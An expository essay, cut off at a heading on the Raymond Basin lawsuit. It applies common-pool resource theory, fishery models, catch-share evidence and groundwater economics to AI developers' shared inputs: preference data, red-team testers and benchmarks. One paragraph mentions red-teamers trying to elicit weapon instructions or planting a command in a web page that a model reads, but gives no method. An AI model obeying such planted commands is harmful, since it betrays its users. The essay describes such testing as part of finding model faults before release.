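# Governing the shared inputs of AI alignment as common-pool resources: preference data, red-team talent and evaluation sets

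## What a common-pool resource is, and what AI developers draw in common

A resource is common-pool if it is hard to exclude users and whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. Fishing grounds and groundwater basins are the usual examples. Keeping boats off the open sea or stopping landowners from sinking wells takes great effort, and a fish or a litre of water that one user takes is gone for the rest. Often each user takes too little to do harm alone, but together their withdrawals deplete the resource, which is why fisheries and aquifers have been so heavily studied and regulated.

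The companies that build large AI models also draw on shared supplies. They pay people to judge which of two model answers is better, bring in specialists to attack a model before its release, and score their models on the same public tests. Each developer knows its own use but not the total. Communities and governments have worked out rules for sharing fish, water and the radio spectrum. Whether any of those rules would help here depends on what runs out, which differs a good deal between inputs.

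### Four kinds of good

For some decades economists sorted goods into two classes only, public and private, a habit that Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *An Overview of the Knowledge Commons*, trace to a 1954 paper by Paul Samuelson. (Charlotte Hess ran a research library at Indiana University; Elinor Ostrom was a political scientist there, and her work on shared resources later won the Nobel prize in economics.) What mattered in the older scheme was exclusion, that is, whether a supplier could keep people from enjoying the good. In 1977 Vincent and Elinor Ostrom set a second attribute beside it. A good is subtractable, or rival, when one person's use reduces what remains for others. Crossing the two attributes gives four classes:

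| | Use by one leaves about as much for others | Use by one leaves less for others |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to keep people out | Public good: a sunset | Common-pool resource: an irrigation system |
| Easy to keep people out | Toll or club good: a journal subscription | Private good: a doughnut |

Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, point out that both attributes are matters of degree, so many goods fall between the cells. Common-pool resources combine two difficulties. People who can't be excluded have little reason to pay for upkeep or to have someone watch for overuse, as with public goods. But each unit a user takes also leaves less for others, as with private goods, so the resource can become congested or polluted and may eventually fail.

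A resource is also distinct from what people take out of it. The stock is the amount that exists now, such as the fish in a bay. The flow is what enters or leaves the stock in a period. Hess and Ostrom hold that sustainable use needs one set of rules about who may enter and another about how much they may take, when, and with what equipment. When a court divides the rights to a groundwater basin, each party receives a share of the flow, not a piece of the basin. A cap, which limits the total amount all users may take in a period, is also a rule about flow.

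### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's correction

Calling something a common-pool resource doesn't settle who owns it or what rules govern it. It may belong to a state, a village, a company, a single person or nobody. The biologist Garrett Hardin blurred the distinction between the resource and the rules for owning and using it in his 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons", which became one of the most cited works in the social sciences. Hardin pictured a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, while everyone shares the damage from the extra grazing, so each herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Economists had made much the same argument about fisheries in the 1950s. Hardin saw two remedies, private ownership and government control.

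The pasture in that story is a case of open access, meaning that anyone may use the resource and no rule limits how much they take. In many real commons, a defined group held the resource, could exclude outsiders, and set limits on its own members. Hardin also assumed that users barely talk to one another and think only of their immediate gain. Hess and Ostrom report that field studies of Californian groundwater basins, African community forests and Nepalese irrigation systems found many groups that did better than those assumptions imply, provided they had suitable rules, clear boundaries and a workable way of settling disputes. Elinor Ostrom drew eight design principles for lasting institutions from such cases.

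In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) conceded part of the criticism, concluding from the critical literature that the biggest mistake in his original essay was leaving out the adjective "unmanaged". But he still took a managed commons to mean either socialism or private enterprise. That leaves out users who write their own rules, which are the cases Ostrom had collected.

Hess and Ostrom accept that the original model still applies where nobody holds rights and users act independently, and they count the collapse of the California sardine fishery among the events that seemed to confirm it. They also describe governments creating open access without meaning to. Many developing countries nationalised land and water that local users had managed, then lacked the money and staff to monitor them, so the old limits lapsed and nothing effective replaced them. In the United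 States, fishing unions tried during the 1950s to limit entry to inshore fisheries and set harvest limits, and the Department of Justice prosecuted them under the Sherman Antitrust Act. AI developers are also competitors, so an agreement among them to ration a shared input could run into the same objection.

### Information that anyone can copy

Much of what AI developers share is information, which at first seems not to fit this analysis. Economists treat knowledge as the textbook public good because one person's use of it leaves no less for others. A dataset, for example, is just as complete after a thousand people have copied it.

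In 2003, Hess and Ostrom split information into three layers. Ideas are the content and are always non-rival. An artifact is a particular expression of ideas, such as a book, a database or a computer file. Two readers cannot borrow the same paper book at once, but any number can open the same digital file. A facility, such as a library or an archive, stores artifacts and makes them available. Facilities have limited capacity and decay if nobody pays for maintenance. New technology can shift these limits. In *A Framework for Analyzing the Knowledge Commons*, Hess and Ostrom (2005) compare digital networks with chainsaws in forests and giant trawlers at sea, which brought congestion and possible depletion to resources that had not otherwise physically changed.

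AI companies' web crawlers have since provided an example. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that 65% of its most expensive traffic came from crawlers reading its content in bulk. Bandwidth for multimedia downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, and during traffic spikes the foundation had difficulty serving human readers. The crawlers left the articles intact but reduced the capacity available to serve them. "Our content is free," the foundation wrote, "but our infrastructure is not." *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a warning for everyone who hosts open material.

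Noroozian and colleagues also cite a finding about a different kind of loss, in which people contribute less to a shared resource. Six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had fallen by 25% relative to comparable sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not readily available. The problem was not overuse of the archive, so a limit on reading would hardly have brought contributors back.

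*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the economist's scheme to AI. It argues that copying a dataset does not diminish it, but that the work of curating, documenting and hosting it, defending its licence and tracking its origins is rivalrous. It concludes that every layer of AI development, from data and models to evaluation and energy, qualifies as a commons. This is true only in the loose sense in which Hess and Ostrom use the word, for anything that a group uses jointly, and they caution that the problems of natural resources "may not necessarily carry over" to knowledge. A dataset that costs money to host may need donors or a fee far more than a quota on readers. Anyone proposing a cap first has to identify which part of the resource one user's use diminishes.

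### Preference data, red-teaming and evaluation sets

Human preference data are records of which of two or more model answers people judged better, and developers use them both to train and to test models. The need arises because nobody can write down precisely, as a mathematical objective, what people want from a model's answers. The judgements serve as a proxy for it, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the standard method. In that method a model writes two answers, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x, and an annotator picks the better one. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r so that the scores predict the choices:

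P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes collecting judgements as a critical bottleneck. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline training, which uses an existing dataset, from online training, which gathers new judgements as it proceeds. Any number of developers can copy an existing dataset, but for new judgements they must recruit from the same population of workers, and each hour of an annotator's work can go to only one developer.

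In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that developers can find its faults before release. A tester might try to talk the model into explaining how to make a weapon, or hide a command in a web page that the model will read, and then record what worked. The developer retrains the model or adds a filter, and the tester tries again. Programs can try many known attacks cheaply. But judging whether an answer about pathogens or network intrusion would really help an attacker may take someone who knows the field, and only some of those people are also good at attacking models. Developers who need such testers therefore seek the same people. A tester who spends a week on one company's model can't spend that week on another's, although everyone can use a method of attack once a tester publishes it.

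An evaluation set is a fixed collection of test items on which developers score models; together with its scoring rules, it is a benchmark. Developers share benchmarks on purpose, because two models' scores are comparable only if both models faced the same questions, whereas they share a supply of preference data and red-teaming because they happen to hire from the same labour market. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines a benchmark as "a shared framework for comparing AI models", typically one that a community of researchers has chosen. Developers may also run benchmarks regularly during a model's development for a quick signal of progress. High scores matter enough commercially that companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to top tests such as ARC-AGI, according to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025). Downloading a test file doesn't use it up, but the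 scores can lose their value. Many benchmarks are public, and *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) notes that open sharing can lead to contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A model trained on the answers can score well without having the skill being tested.

### Five questions for every resource

Cod, aquifers and annotators have little in common on the surface, so a comparison needs the same questions for each.

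1. Does use by one leave less for others? If it does not, a cap protects nothing. The answer may differ between parts of the same input, as it does between a preference dataset and the working hours of the people who could extend it.

2. Does it regrow, and how fast? Fish breed and rain refills aquifers, so a catch forgone this year can mean more fish next year. Working hours behave differently. They come back every morning however many the developers bought the day before, and an hour that nobody uses today does not add one tomorrow. Unseen test questions come back only when someone writes them.

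3. Can anyone shut users out at reasonable cost? Nobody can recall a test file once others have downloaded it, while an owner who keeps the questions secret stands a better chance. An annotator's hour is easy to reserve by contract. That pushes it towards the private-good corner of the table, where prices already do some of the rationing, and it raises a doubt about whether annotation is a common-pool resource in the strict sense at all.

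4. Can anyone measure the stock and the withdrawals? A quota is a number, and someone has to check it. A meter on a well records what the owner pumps. A developer can count its own annotation hours and its own runs on a benchmark, but an outsider mostly depends on the developer for both figures.

5. Does limiting use protect it better than making more? With a wild fish stock there may be little choice but to catch less. People make AI inputs, so they can write new test items or train new testers, and they can also get more out of each judgement they pay for. Preferences can come from language models as well as from people, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) records. Another approach keeps the human annotators and trains several reward models side by side, then sends the annotators only those pairs of answers on which the models disagree most.

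## Fisheries: how open access empties a stock, and what catch limits achieve

Fisheries are the standard example of a common-pool resource, and economists have had a workable model of them since the 1950s. Governments have since tried enough remedies for overfishing, in enough places, for researchers to compare the results.

### The Gordon–Schaefer model

The model takes its name from two 1954 papers. Milner Schaefer, a biologist who studied tuna, supplied the equation for how a fish population responds to fishing, and the economist H. Scott Gordon supplied the argument about profit. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) proposed that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation was really a sign that fisheries earned no economic rent, which is the profit left after every cost, including what the crews and owners could have earned elsewhere.

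Let S be the stock in tonnes and K the largest stock that the waters can support. In a year the stock grows by

rS(1 − S/K)

where r is the growth rate of a small population with plenty of food. A small stock grows slowly because it has few parents, and a stock close to K grows slowly because food and space run short. Growth is fastest at half of K.

Boats then take a catch of

qES

where E is the number of boats that fish for the year and q is the fraction of the stock that one boat takes. The same boat catches less when fish are scarce. If the number of boats stays constant, the stock settles at the level where growth equals catch:

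rS(1 − S/K) = qES, which gives S = K(1 − qE/r)

Putting this S back into the catch formula gives qKE(1 − qE/r), the catch that a fleet of E boats can land year after year. Plotted against the number of boats, this catch is a parabola. Extra boats raise the yearly catch until the stock falls to half of K, and lower it after that. Fisheries scientists call the top of the curve, rK/4, the maximum sustainable yield.

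Suppose fish sell at a price p per tonne and a boat costs c a year. The fleet's profit is then pqES − cE, or E(pqS − c). Under open access anyone may join, so new boats arrive for as long as a boat earns more than it costs. They stop arriving when pqS = c, which leaves a stock of

S = c/(pq)

This formula doesn't contain r or K, so the stock left under open access depends only on price, cost and catching power. If those are the same, a slow-breeding species ends up at the same stock as a fast-breeding one but supports fewer boats.

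Suppose an invented fishery has a carrying capacity (K) of 100,000 tonnes, an intrinsic growth rate (r) of 0.4 a year and a catchability (q) of 0.001 per boat per year. Fish sell for $1,000 a tonne, and a boat costs $20,000 a year to run. Open access leaves 20,000 tonnes in the water, because at that level a boat catches 20 tonnes a year and only just covers its costs. The fleet's 320 boats land 6,400 tonnes a year, worth $6.4 million, which equals their total costs.

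A single owner of the same waters would limit the fleet to maximize total profit. Each extra boat lowers the settled stock by 250 tonnes, which reduces every boat's annual catch by a quarter of a tonne, worth $250. Profit per boat is therefore $80,000 − $250 × E, and total profit peaks at 160 boats. At that fleet size, the stock settles at 60,000 tonnes. The owner uses half as many boats as the open-access fleet but lands 50% more fish, 9,600 tonnes a year, and makes $6.4 million.

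This outcome doesn't last without an owner. If a newcomer joins the 160 boats, it makes a profit of $39,750, while the others lose $250 each, or $40,000 in all. The fleet as a whole is $250 worse off, but the newcomer still gains by joining, as the herdsman did on Hardin's pasture. The incentive is almost the same for the 162nd boat.

Such a fishery can look very productive in its early years. If 320 boats arrived at an untouched stock of 100,000 tonnes, they would at first catch fish at a rate of 32,000 tonnes a year, while the stock can never replace more than 10,000 tonnes a year. For a while, most of the catch would come from depleting the stock, so early landings would be a poor guide to what the boats could catch later.

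If better equipment, such as sonar or larger nets, doubles q to 0.002, the open-access stock falls further, to 10,000 tonnes. The fishery then supports 180 boats, which land a total of 3,600 tonnes and still make no profit. Doubling the price of fish would also halve the stock.

These results all depend on the growth term. The single owner leaves 60,000 tonnes in the water because those fish breed, whereas an annotator's unused hours don't produce more hours later.

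### A few large users

The textbook fishery has either one owner or unlimited entry. Many shared resources instead have four or five big users and few others, and the model covers them too. In these cases, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no user can gain by changing only their own. Molina (2017), in *The Economics of Fisheries Management Course Notes*, introduces it alongside the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of people who do worse because each acts in their own interest.

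Write E₀ for the open-access number of boats, here 320, and b for the amount by which one more boat lowers the profit of every boat, here $250. Profit per boat is then b(E₀ − E). A user who already runs Eᵢ boats and adds another gains b(E₀ − E) from the new boat and loses bEᵢ on the boats they already had. The user stops adding boats when the gain and the loss are equal:

Eᵢ = E₀ − E

If n users face the same prices and costs, they all choose the same Eᵢ, and E = nEᵢ. It follows that

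E = E₀ × n/(n + 1)

Four independent users together run 256 boats, 64 each, which is four fifths as many as under open access. Each user bears a quarter of the damage an extra boat does, so each holds back somewhat, but far too little to reach the single owner's result.

| Independent users | Boats in all | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 60,000 | 9,600 | $6.4 million |
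| 2 | 213 | 46,700 | 9,960 | $5.7 million |
| 4 | 256 | 36,000 | 9,220 | $4.1 million |
| 10 | 291 | 27,300 | 7,930 | $2.1 million |
| Open access | 320 | 20,000 | 6,400 | none |

Two users together still make most of the money available, four make about two thirds of it, and ten make about one third. If a few large developers account for most of the demand for an AI input, the middle rows of the table are a better guide than the bottom one. The developers would overuse the input, but by less than Hardin's story implies, because each would notice part of the damage in its own results.

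The calculation assumes that users care about the long-run stock, but a company that needs cash this year will fish harder. It also assumes that they make no agreement. Four users who agreed to run 40 boats each would collect the full $6.4 million, or $1.6 million each. But if three of them kept to that, the fourth would earn the most by running 100 boats, which would bring in $2.5 million and cut the others to $1 million each. Such a deal needs someone to count boats and punish cheating, and competition law may prohibit it between competing companies.

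### Catch limits and the race to fish

The yearly cap on a fishery's catch is called the total allowable catch. Scientists carry out a stock assessment, an estimate of how many fish there are, and recommend a tonnage. The regulator sets the limit, which may differ from the recommendation, counts landings through the year and closes the fishery once they reach the limit. Japan introduced limits based on assessments in 1997. The United States had added plans for rebuilding depleted stocks to its fisheries law in 1996, and the European Union reformed its common fisheries policy along similar lines in 2002, according to *Fish populations around the world are improving* (2020) by Sustainable Fisheries UW, a University of Washington group.

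A catch limit can protect the fish without making the fishermen better off. Suppose the regulator of the invented fishery sets the right limit, holding the stock at 60,000 tonnes and allowing a catch of 9,600 tonnes a year. At that stock a boat can land 60 tonnes in a full year, so 160 boats would be enough. But a boat that lands 60 tonnes makes $40,000 profit, and nobody owns a share of the catch until they land it, so more boats join. If a boat costs $20,000 a year whether it is fishing or tied up, the fleet grows to 480 boats, at which point the season lasts four months and profit is zero. The stock is then three times as large as it would be under open access, and the fleet is 50% larger.

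Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, in *Slowing the race to fish*, describe what this race does to an industry. Owners buy bigger boats and engines than the catch justifies. Everyone lands fish in the same few weeks, which gluts the market, so much of the catch is sold cheaply for freezing or canning. Crews go out in bad weather because the season may end before the weather improves. They point out that a limit on the industry's total catch doesn't remove the incentive to race and can make it stronger. In the Alaskan halibut fishery, for example, the season had shrunk by the early 1990s to a few openings of about a day each.

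The usual solution is to divide the cap before the season starts. Francis Christy, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, suggested this in the 1970s, and *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, a history of Gordon's model, connects tradable quotas with Gordon's point about missing ownership. Under individual transferable quotas, each holder has a fixed percentage of the total allowable catch and may sell or lease it. A holder of 1% of 9,600 tonnes may land 96 tonnes in any month, and has no reason to hurry because rivals can't take that share. Owners with expensive boats do better to sell their quota to owners with cheaper ones, and the fleet shrinks towards the 160 boats that the catch requires. The wider term "catch shares" also covers quotas held by cooperatives and exclusive rights to an area of sea.

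Shares also give holders a reason to want a healthy stock. In the invented fishery, a tonne of quota is worth about $667 a year, which is the $1,000 price less about $333 in boat costs. If the stock thins out, each tonne costs more to catch and the quota loses value. That might persuade holders to accept a lower cap this year for a larger one later. But it doesn't make them honest about their own landings, because a holder of 1% who secretly lands an extra tonne keeps all of it and bears only about 1% of the damage. The regulator therefore still has to check the boats.

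### Evidence on catch shares

The claim that catch shares end the race to fish has the best evidence. Birkenbach and colleagues compared 39 US fisheries that adopted catch shares with 39 individually matched controls, before and after the change. Seasons grew longer on average, whether the researchers pooled all the data or combined separate estimates for each pair. All the fisheries are in one country, so differences in national law and policing can't explain the result.

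Although seasons lengthened on average, they became shorter in several fisheries, which tended to be fisheries for low-value fish that boats catch alongside more valuable ones. In New England, for instance, the cod season lengthened and the haddock season shortened, each compared with its control. Birkenbach's dissertation, *More Value From the Same Fish* (2018), explains that when crews no longer have to race for the valuable species, they may spread that catch over the year and take the cheaper fish earlier to get it out of the way. The dissertation tests this idea on Norwegian groundfish boats and finds the same pattern.

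The comparison may also overstate how much shares lengthen the season. When a fishery adopts shares, some boats leave it, and if they move into a neighbouring fishery that serves as a control, they will shorten the season there. A longer season benefits fishermen and their customers, but its length does not directly measure the number of fish.

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared fisheries with and without individual transferable quotas, using records of 11,135 commercial fisheries from 1950 to 2003. By 2003, 121 of them had these quotas or a close variant. There were no worldwide figures for fish numbers, so the study counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch up to then. By this measure, about 27% of the world's fisheries were in collapse in 2003. The share was about half as high among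 fisheries with quotas as among the rest.

Quota fisheries might have been healthier to begin with, and most were in a few places, such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. To account for this, Costello and colleagues limited the comparison to ecosystems and types of fish where quotas existed, matched quota fisheries with similar ones elsewhere, and compared each fishery with its own past. The estimated reduction in the chance of collapse was 13.7 percentage points in a simple regression. Matching lowered the average difference to about 7 points, with a further gain of around half a point for every year that quotas remained in force. That yearly gain was roughly the rate at which other fisheries were getting worse, so on these estimates quotas stopped the decline. Before adopting quotas, the same fisheries had been heading towards collapse much like the others.

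Costello and colleagues also estimated that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970, only 9% would have been in collapse by 2003. That is a large extrapolation from 121 fisheries. Matching fisheries by ecosystem and species can't show how quotas would work under a government that doesn't police its ports.

A more basic problem is that the comparison can't separate the effect of dividing the cap from the effect of having one. An individual quota is a share of a scientifically set cap, so a fishery that adopts quotas usually has a cap, a stock assessment and a count of landings. Many of the other 11,000 fisheries had none of these. In the invented fishery, the whole benefit to the stock comes from the cap, and the whole benefit to profits comes from dividing it. Costello and colleagues therefore have decent evidence for the whole package, but much less for the tradable shares in particular.

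Catch size is also a poor measure of stock size. In the model, stocks of 40,000 and 60,000 tonnes each support a yearly catch of 9,600 tonnes. A low catch may mean that a stock is badly depleted, or that a strict regulator is letting it recover. Costello and colleagues accept that measuring the stock itself would be better. They argue that their definition probably overcounts collapses, and that this makes their test of quotas cautious.

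### Whether managed stocks have recovered

*Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) used a database of stock assessments that had grown from 166 fish populations in 2009 to 882, covering about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were increasing and had reached the levels managers aim for. Where management was less developed, boats took about three times as large a fraction of the fish each year, and stocks were about half as abundant as the assessed ones. Across about 30 countries with information on management, stocks were healthier or improving where management was more intense.

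Fishing pressure on the assessed stocks rose until the mid-1990s and then fell as the United States, Japan and the European Union tightened their rules, which is consistent with management having worked. But the countries that manage fisheries intensively tend to be rich, and a rich country can also reduce pressure on its stocks by paying fishermen to leave the industry or buying fish abroad. "Management" in this study includes much besides catch limits. India, Indonesia and China, which together land 30% to 40% of the world's catch, have hardly any assessed stocks. According to Columbia Basin Bulletin's *UW Study Says Effective Fisheries Management Is Working*, which carries the university's announcement, conservation groups paid for most of the work, and individual authors received money from sources that included 12 fishing companies.

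The strongest published challenge concerns how stocks are averaged. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, summarised the same database in ten ways that earlier researchers had used. Some gave larger stocks more weight, and others counted all stocks equally. They also tried two targets, the one in each stock's own assessment and a stricter one of half the stock's largest recorded size. Six of the ten summaries showed recovery. Up to 48% of individual stocks were still below target, and up to 46% were shrinking.

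Weighting stocks by size makes sense for questions about food supply, and counting each stock once makes sense for questions about the variety of species. Britten and colleagues find that the share of stocks being fished too hard fell from a peak of 59% in 1989 to 40% in 2016. The share of stocks below their target size fell less, from 57% in 2007 to 48%. So the evidence that limits reduce fishing is fairly good, but whether the fish have come back is harder to say and varies a lot from stock to stock.

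The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) uses a broader sample, and its figures are worse. In its June 2026 report, 62.4% of stocks were at sustainable levels, down from 64.5% in the previous edition, and the other 37.6% were overfished. According to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026), the report covers about 70% of the world's fisheries and the sustainable share is the lowest so far. In *Five takeaways from the FAO SOFIA report 2026* (2026), the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries as sustainable, attributes part of the change to the FAO's method, so the drop of about two points may overstate how much stocks worsened in two years. The long-run decline is clear enough, though, as Britten and colleagues estimate that the overfished share has risen by about 4% a decade since the 1970s.

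The FAO classes a stock as overfished if it is below 80% of the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield, as Down To Earth's *UNOC3* (2025) explains. In the invented fishery, that threshold would be 40,000 tonnes. The FAO counts small and large stocks equally. When its 2025 review instead weighted stocks by how much fish they produce, 77.2% of landings came from sustainable stocks, according to Farming News' *FAO releases the most detailed global assessment of marine fish stocks* (2025). Large fisheries are generally in better condition than small ones.

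The total catch can stay steady while the share of depleted stocks grows, because boats can move to new grounds and new species when the old ones fail. Wild fisheries landed about 92 million tonnes in 2024, and the annual catch has stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes since the late 1980s, according to FAO's *SOFIA 2026* (2026).

### When the assessment is wrong

A catch limit depends on an accurate estimate of the stock. Suppose the regulator of the invented fishery sets a quota of 9,600 tonnes because it estimates the stock at 60,000 tonnes, when the true figure is 30,000. A stock of that size grows by 8,400 tonnes a year, so in the first year it shrinks by 1,200 tonnes, or about 4%, which surveys are unlikely to detect. But a smaller stock grows more slowly while the quota stays the same, so the loss gets bigger each year. If the fish keep to dense schools that boats can find even when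 few are left, the fleet can legally go on filling its quota until the last fish are gone in the tenth year.

Regulators can reduce this danger by resetting the quota each year as a percentage of the estimated stock. The 9,600 tonnes were 16% of 60,000. With a correct estimate of 30,000, the quota would be 4,800 tonnes and the stock would recover. But errors in the estimate still do harm. If assessments are always double the true stock, the fleet takes 32% of the fish each year, and the stock settles at 20,000 tonnes, the same level as under open access.

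In 1977 Canada took control of the waters off Newfoundland out to 200 miles and set a yearly limit on the catch of northern cod, on the advice of government scientists. During the 1980s the scientists overestimated the stock, partly because the trawlers' catches stayed good. Cod gather in schools, and crews with modern equipment kept finding them as the stock shrank. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. It did not lift the moratorium until 2024.

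Britten and colleagues, citing a 1996 study by Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire, blame the cod collapse on a bias in how people use uncertain estimates. When several readings of the data are plausible, there is strong short-term pressure to choose the most optimistic one, since it allows the largest catch. The fishery had a catch limit and a scientific staff, so neither the open access Hardin described nor a shortage of science explains the collapse.

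Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, measured how common such errors are. Nobody can count the fish in the sea, so they compared 756 past estimates, for 230 of the world's best-studied stocks, with the latest estimates for the same years. The latest estimates are based on more data. Scientists making an assessment in 2020, for example, also re-estimate how many fish there were in 2010, with ten more years of data than was available at the time.

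On average, the original estimates of a stock's size, relative to its historical maximum, were 11.5% too high, but 17% were more than one and a half times the later estimate and 8.5% were more than double. The overestimates were largest, and did the most harm, for stocks that later proved to have collapsed. The original figures for those stocks were about double what scientists estimated with 14 years of hindsight. Scientists had tended to underestimate healthy stocks.

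Edgar and colleagues also found what they call "phantom recoveries". Assessments of overfished stocks often showed the population rising in the last few years, but the rise disappeared in later assessments. A manager who saw such a rise would conclude that the existing limits were working. After correcting for the bias, they estimate that 24 of the 230 stocks have collapsed, compared with 13 in current assessments. In *Taking stock of global fisheries* (2024), a commentary on the study, Rainer Froese and Daniel Pauly similarly conclude that current models overestimate how productive stocks are and how fast they recover.

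The latest assessment is also an estimate and could be wrong. Selection may explain some of the contrast between healthy and overfished stocks. If a stock counts as overfished because its latest estimate happens to be too low, older estimates will look too high beside it. Edgar and colleagues got much the same result when they reclassified the stocks by their condition five years earlier, which partly addresses this concern. The 11.5% average doesn't depend on the classification. The figure of 24 collapsed stocks is less secure because it assumes that today's assessments are as biased as earlier ones were.

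These are also among the best-documented fisheries in the world, with an average of 47 years of data each. Anyone estimating a pool of human annotators or testers by the same methods would start with far less data. Edgar and colleagues recommend smaller quotas to allow for error, surveys that don't rely on the fishing boats' own catches, and a separate "red team" of assessors to argue the pessimistic case. They also want reserves where nobody fishes, so that scientists can tell the effects of fishing from those of a warming sea.

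Delay can do lasting harm even after everyone accepts the new figures. Some fish breed poorly when they are very scarce, so their stocks may not recover as they would in the Gordon–Schaefer model, where a stock recovers from any level once fishing stops. Edgar and colleagues cite badly depleted stocks that hardly recovered after fishing had fallen sharply.

### Who holds the quota

Dividing a catch limit into quotas creates valuable rights, and governments must decide who gets them. They have mostly given quotas for free to people already fishing, in proportion to their past catches. This wins the support of the existing fleet, which might otherwise block the reform, but later arrivals have to buy quotas.

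The price of entry can be high. In the invented fishery, a newcomer needs 60 tonnes of quota to keep one boat busy. Leasing it costs up to $40,000 a year, twice the cost of the boat. Buying it costs about $800,000 if investors expect a 5% return. Owners who received their quota free can catch the same fish with the same boat without that expense. The system has preserved the rent that open access would have destroyed, but nearly all of it goes to the first generation of holders. When they retire, they can sell the quota or lease it out and live on the income.

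Two Icelandic fishermen took this complaint to the United Nations Human Rights Committee. Iceland had based its quotas on catches in the early 1980s. It refused the two men a quota, then prosecuted them for fishing without one. In 2007 a majority of the committee found that Iceland had discriminated against them. The majority accepted that a country may limit its catch, but objected that a quota which began as a temporary allocation of a public resource had become the permanent private property of those who were fishing at the time.

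Trade also tends to concentrate quota among fewer owners. Cutting the fleet from 480 boats to 160 lowers costs, but the crews and home ports of the 320 boats that leave may see none of the savings. Birkenbach and colleagues, who favour catch shares, concede that some of the reported cost reductions come from such consolidation and may not benefit a fishing community as a whole. A company with a large enough share of the quota might also be able to pay less to its crews or to smaller boats that lease from it.

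Some regulators limit how much of a fishery's quota any one owner may hold, and others reserve part of it for communities. TerraDaily's *New Study Offers Solution To Global Fisheries Collapse* (2008) reports that both measures have in some cases helped ports survive, and that dividing shares between fishermen and fish processors can be contentious. However, a holding limit also keeps some of the quota with boats that are more expensive to run. A regulator could instead auction the quota every few years or charge a yearly fee for it. Newcomers would compete on the same terms as everyone else, and the public would receive the rent, but the existing fleet would have much less reason to agree to a cap.

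## Groundwater: metering, court-set rights and pumping fees

Landowners who pump from the same aquifer, a layer of sand, gravel or porous rock that holds water, share a stock much as fishing boats do. Fish stocks grow by breeding, whereas rain and rivers refill an aquifer at a rate that depends little on how much water is already there. Leaving water in the ground keeps the water level high, which makes pumping cheaper, and provides a reserve for dry years, but it doesn't produce more water. Annotators' working hours also arrive at a steady rate, but unused hours can't be saved for later.

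Basins often refill slowly, so one may take decades to recover what pumps removed in a few years. Pumping is also harder to observe than fishing, because inspectors can weigh a catch in port but a well without a meter leaves no record. Owners see the water level fall in their own wells but can't tell how much of the drop is due to the weather, their own pumping or their neighbours'.

Pumping too much groundwater can permanently damage a basin. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, explains that a basin has a safe yield, the average amount of water that nature puts back each year. If users take more than that for long enough, the sand and gravel pack together and can never again hold as much water. The land above may also sink. Near a coast, once the water level drops below sea level, salt water moves in and ruins the wells closest to the shore, then those further inland.

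A ruined basin also stops being useful as a reservoir, and around Los Angeles this storage mattered more than the water itself. In 1985, pumping an acre-foot of water there (about 1,230 cubic metres) cost around $134, while the same amount of imported water cost $240. Storing an acre-foot in water towers cost about $57,500, so replacing the short-term storage of a single coastal basin would have cost about $3 billion.

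### How each pumper raises the neighbours' costs

Suppose ten identical farms share a basin of 10,000 acres, and each pumps 1,000 acre-feet a year. Water fills a tenth of the ground's volume, so removing 1,000 acre-feet lowers the basin's water level by one foot. Lifting an acre-foot of water by one foot costs 20 cents.

One extra acre-foot lowers the level by a thousandth of a foot. From then on, the ten farms lift their 10,000 acre-feet from slightly deeper, which costs them

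10,000 × $0.20 × 0.001 = $2 a year

The water level stays down until somebody pumps less, so the $2 loss recurs every year. At 5% interest, that equals a single loss of $40 today. The farm that pumped the extra water bears a tenth of it, $4.

If using one more unit costs n equal users C in total, the user who takes it bears C/n and the others bear the rest. Suppose ten equal farms share a basin, and pumping one more acre-foot costs them $40 in total, or $4 each. If that acre-foot earns the farm that pumps it $15 after its own pumping bill, the farm comes out $11 ahead, but the ten farms together are $25 worse off. A fee of $36 per acre-foot, the part of the cost that falls on the other nine, would make the farm leave the water in the ground. If a hundred farms shared the basin, each would bear only 40 cents of the $40.

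A farm also has a reason to pump now because it has no claim to water it leaves in the ground for a dry year, and its neighbours can pump that water first. Ostrom takes this point from the economist Donald Negri, who called it a strategic externality to distinguish it from the rise in lifting costs. Together the two effects produce what Ostrom calls a pumping race.

### The Raymond Basin lawsuit

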